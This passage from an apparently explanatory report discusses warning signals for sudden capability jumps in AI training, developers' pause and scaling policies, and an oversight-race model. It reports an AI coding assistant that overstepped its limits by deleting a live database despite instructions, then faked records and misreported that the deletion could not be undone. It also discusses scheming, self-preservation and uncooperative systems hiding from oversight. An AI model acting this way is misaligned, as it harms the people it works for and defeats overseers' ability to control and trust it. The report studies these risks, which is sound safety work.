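| Day 30 | Day 25.3 | 4.7 days | 3.0–7.8 days |
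| Day 60 | Day 50.6 | 9.4 days | 6.0–15.6 days |
| Day 90 | Day 75.9 | 14.1 days | 9.0–23.4 days |

The first row is the point at which induction heads appear in Pythia, about step 1,000 of 143,000.

The rule may not hold for frontier training runs. Howe found it in two-layer networks learning one ability under constant training conditions. Developers of large models often change the learning rate and the data during training, and either change could move the transition after the alarm has gone off.

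The alarm can also come up to two days late if a monitor measures the network once a day and waits for two consecutive readings above the threshold. A two-day delay would leave about seven of the nine days before a transition on day 60, and the transition at hour 15 would be over before the first reading.

Nine days' warning is enough to run extra tests or restrict access to the model, but most safety work takes longer. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, and it set aside at least six weeks when it delayed a training run in late 2026 to improve security and alignment. The fine-tuning forecasts of Snell and colleagues reach 5 to 11 months ahead at recent growth rates, which would leave enough time for work of that kind. Neither warning would be long enough for a research problem that nobody knows how to solve.

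### Pausing the run

The main argument for optimism is that a developer can save the weights, halt training and resume weeks later, and the network learns nothing in the meantime. Two hours of warning would then be as good as two weeks, as long as the developer trusts the alarm enough to let it halt the run automatically.

A signal that appears only as the transition happens might still leave enough time for alignment work. During pretraining, a model only predicts text, so a new ability has little effect on the world until someone uses the model or steals its weights. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks is riskier because the model runs programs and uses tools while it trains, so it could use a new ability before anyone saw the signal.

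In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

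Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading developer can hold back a run and use the time, but Anthropic planned the delay before the run began. Stopping a run halfway through because of a signal that might be false would be a harder decision.

#### Competition

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that paused for six weeks twice a year could lose most of a lead of that size.

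Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI development to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Amodei rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. As a first step toward slowing down, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

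Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous level of ability, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Amodei replies that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

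#### The cost of false alarms

In the earlier example, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate went off correctly about 1.9 times and falsely about 4.9 times in 100 monitoring periods. If every alarm halted a 90-day run for a week, the pauses would add about 48 days, of which 34 would be unnecessary. That is longer than the delay Amodei called very substantial.

A two-stage response would delay training less. Suppose each alarm halts training for one day of testing, and the developer extends the halt by a full week only if the tests confirm the alarm. If the tests are always right, the total delay falls to about 20 days. The developer could save another week by testing while training continues, but only if the warning comes early enough; with two hours of warning, it would have to stop the run before testing.

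Barez and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Researchers who forecast whether a model will memorise a particular text, such as private data, try above all to avoid misses, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, whereas a false alarm only wastes the compute for a small trial run. Alarms on small trial runs can therefore be sensitive, but an alarm that halts the large run needs a low false-alarm rate.

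#### Abilities that nobody has named

A pause also needs a condition for ending it. If the previous-token alarm halts a run, the developer knows to test for copying. After a general signal, such as a fall in the local learning coefficient, evaluators would not know what to test for, and the new ability would not appear while training was stopped.

A developer could continue training in short stretches under tighter security and run a broad set of tests after each one. This could catch an unexpected ability soon after it appeared, if one of the tests covered it.

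#### Transitions after training

Some abilities appear only after the training run, when developers add tools, find better prompts or give the model more attempts at a problem. Monitoring during training would not detect these abilities, and the equivalent of pausing the run would be to withdraw a model that people already use. The developer can't do that if it has published the weights.

Rare behaviour may also appear only under heavy use. Suppose one query in a million draws out a harmful answer. A test with 1,000 queries will probably miss it, but a service that handles a billion queries should expect about 1,000 such answers. "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" (Jones et al., 2025) describes a way to predict such behaviour from a small sample. The method estimates how likely each query in the sample is to produce the harmful behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities to extrapolate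 how the maximum would rise with more queries. The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the sample contained. This could give a warning before release, but only for a behaviour that the tester has specified.

### What developers and the EU require

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, has no trigger based on signals from inside a network. Its thresholds describe what models can do. The one most relevant to sudden progress concerns the automation of AI research, and Anthropic considers it crossed in either of two cases:

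- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress reaches twice the expected rate, and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

A doubled rate means two years of progress in one. The policy illustrates this with effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. If hardware and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain per year, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

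Such an acceleration would also halve any safety margin that developers measure in compute. The first version of the policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic had tested and a dangerous threshold. With ninefold growth, a sixfold buffer lasts

12 × log 6 / log 9 ≈ 9.8 months,

and with 81-fold growth it lasts 4.9 months.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for the buffer in October 2024. According to Anthropic (2026), its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It judged the risk to be minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. An abrupt transition would make them necessary.

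At the same time, Anthropic began testing less often. It had been testing every three months, but found that this pushed teams to run tests frequently instead of well. The new interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements after training.

Anthropic's current policy has no numerical margin. It requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. These deadlines are for publication, and the company could act sooner. But a signal that came nine days before a transition could easily fall between two reports.

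The required response has also become weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now commits to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

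- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, which is when the pressure to ignore an alarm would be greatest. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, but it has not promised to.

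The threshold is hard to assess. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective. In November, according to The Straits Times, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The policy's threshold involves a doubling, but the July revision specifies that AI progress has to accelerate overall. Help from AI that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not meet it.

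#### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the EU

In May 2024, the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposed "early warning evaluations" to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. The company aimed to repeat them with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. An alert would lead to a response plan. The 2025 revisions kept the idea, under the name "alert threshold", but replaced the fixed intervals with regular testing.

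The size of such a margin depends on the forecasts examined in earlier sections, because a developer setting an alert threshold has to know how much a model could improve before the next test. On AISI's Zero Energy network, performance went from no successes to near-certain success between two models, so an alert threshold based on the score for complete attacks would have given no warning. A threshold based on partial progress or success with hints would be better.

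OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. The Critical level is therefore the one that could interrupt training. The framework sets no numerical margin.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves most of the numbers to the companies that sign it, including risk tiers, safety margins and the trigger points for lighter tests during development. The trigger points can be based on time, training compute or stages of development, among other things. A company that finds the risks unacceptable has to reduce them before going ahead.

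In these versions, the triggers are test results, judgements about capability, or milestones such as an amount of compute, and none is a measurement of a network's internals. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models, but it is looking for misaligned behaviour. This monitoring might reveal a new ability when a model misuses it, which would be too late for a leading indicator.

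### Proposed warning systems

Barez and colleagues outline how monitoring could become part of training:

1. Measure a chosen quantity at each checkpoint, either a test score or a progress measure from inside the network.
2. Decide in advance what range is acceptable and what to do if the quantity leaves it.
3. If it does, intervene, for example by changing the training data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
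4. Test whether the intervention worked, and whether the ability returns as training continues.

The second step matters most when lead time is short. A developer with nine days of warning can't spend a week debating whether the signal is serious. The third step also makes a late alarm more useful, because going back to a checkpoint from before the transition removes the ability from the model. The ability would probably return if training continued unchanged.

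No published system carries out the whole loop at scale. The closest example uses persona vectors during fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait such as flattery or malice. Researchers can track changes in the model's personality by measuring movement along this direction, and can limit those changes by steering the model's activity during training. They can also use the vector before training to identify examples that would bring out the trait.

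The best-developed intervention for abilities is to filter the training data so that the model doesn't learn them. The Deep Ignorance project removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not learn the targeted knowledge, and it was hard to add through later fine-tuning. A developer that does this successfully doesn't need to know when the ability would have arrived, but it does have to name the ability before training and find the relevant data. Nobody knows whether the method would stay effective and affordable for frontier models.

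#### Indications and warning

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a warning system for governments and companies. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list indicators, the things an adversary might do while preparing to attack. They then look for indications, or evidence that these things are happening, and they plan responses in advance.

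For AI, the report lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning level depends on where they appear:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
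| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, with large-scale harm |

One of the report's examples shows that the levels can be hard to apply. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be reversed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count deception, self-preservation and scheming as indicators in this case. The incident fits level 2 because it was isolated, but it also involved concealment, harm and three indicators at once, which are all signs of level 4.

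The system also tracks how models behave rather than which abilities they are about to gain. An indicator that appears in the laboratory can warn of trouble in real use. But the system would give no warning if a model behaved well until it abruptly gained a dangerous ability.

#### A model of the oversight race

The research group EleutherAI has tried to work out what people can learn from such signals, using a mathematical model of AI systems that help build their successors. The model divides these systems' work into cooperative work, which helps people oversee the next generation, and uncooperative work, which makes that oversight harder. In the model, each kind tends to produce more of itself, but some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Developers find and correct part of this problem.

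Under EleutherAI's central estimates, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. Either halving the accident rate or making detection and repair three to six times as effective would bring the share to just under 10%. The inputs are uncertain, and the model treats all misbehaviour as passing itself on to later systems, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true today.

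The observed rate of misbehaviour usually rises with the true rate, because uncooperative systems can hide only part of what they do. But the rise is an ambiguous warning, because for every simulated path that ends well, there is one that looks almost the same and ends badly. An alarm that caught all the bad paths would therefore also go off on good ones.

### Whether anyone would act

If Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms is right, people would dispute such signals instead of acting on them. The institute behind the indications-and-warning report ran two simulations of an AI crisis and found that policymakers understood little about what a loss of control could involve. Anthropic's record can also support this view, since the company made its promise to pause conditional and adopted a much shorter wait than its chief executive had recommended. But it also delayed its next model by at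 least six weeks without any alarm, so commercial pressure does not always prevent a delay.

Others expect trouble to develop gradually, with many warnings. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider a gradual loss of control the most likely kind. In EleutherAI's model, people likewise don't hand over control at a single moment, so they would have repeated chances to notice a bad trend and correct it. Repeated warnings, if each turned out to be right, could also build agreement that a single alarm can't.

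This view is more convincing for loss of control than for individual abilities, because loss of control depends on how many systems misbehave and how well people catch them. Partial signs of hacking ability had appeared in Claude Mythos Preview's predecessors months earlier, while Zero Energy went from never beaten to always beaten within a few months. Gradual change can also make action harder, because no one week looks like the right time to stop.

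A gradual transition can still be fast. EleutherAI measures time from the point where AI doubles the speed of AI development. In its typical simulated failure, uncooperative behaviour passes 20% about 1.4 years after that point, but in the fastest it takes about five months. If the nearly twofold speed-up METR found is the same measure, Anthropic was already close to the starting point in November 2026. In the fastest case, a company that publishes a risk report every three to six months might publish only one before uncooperative behaviour reached 20%.
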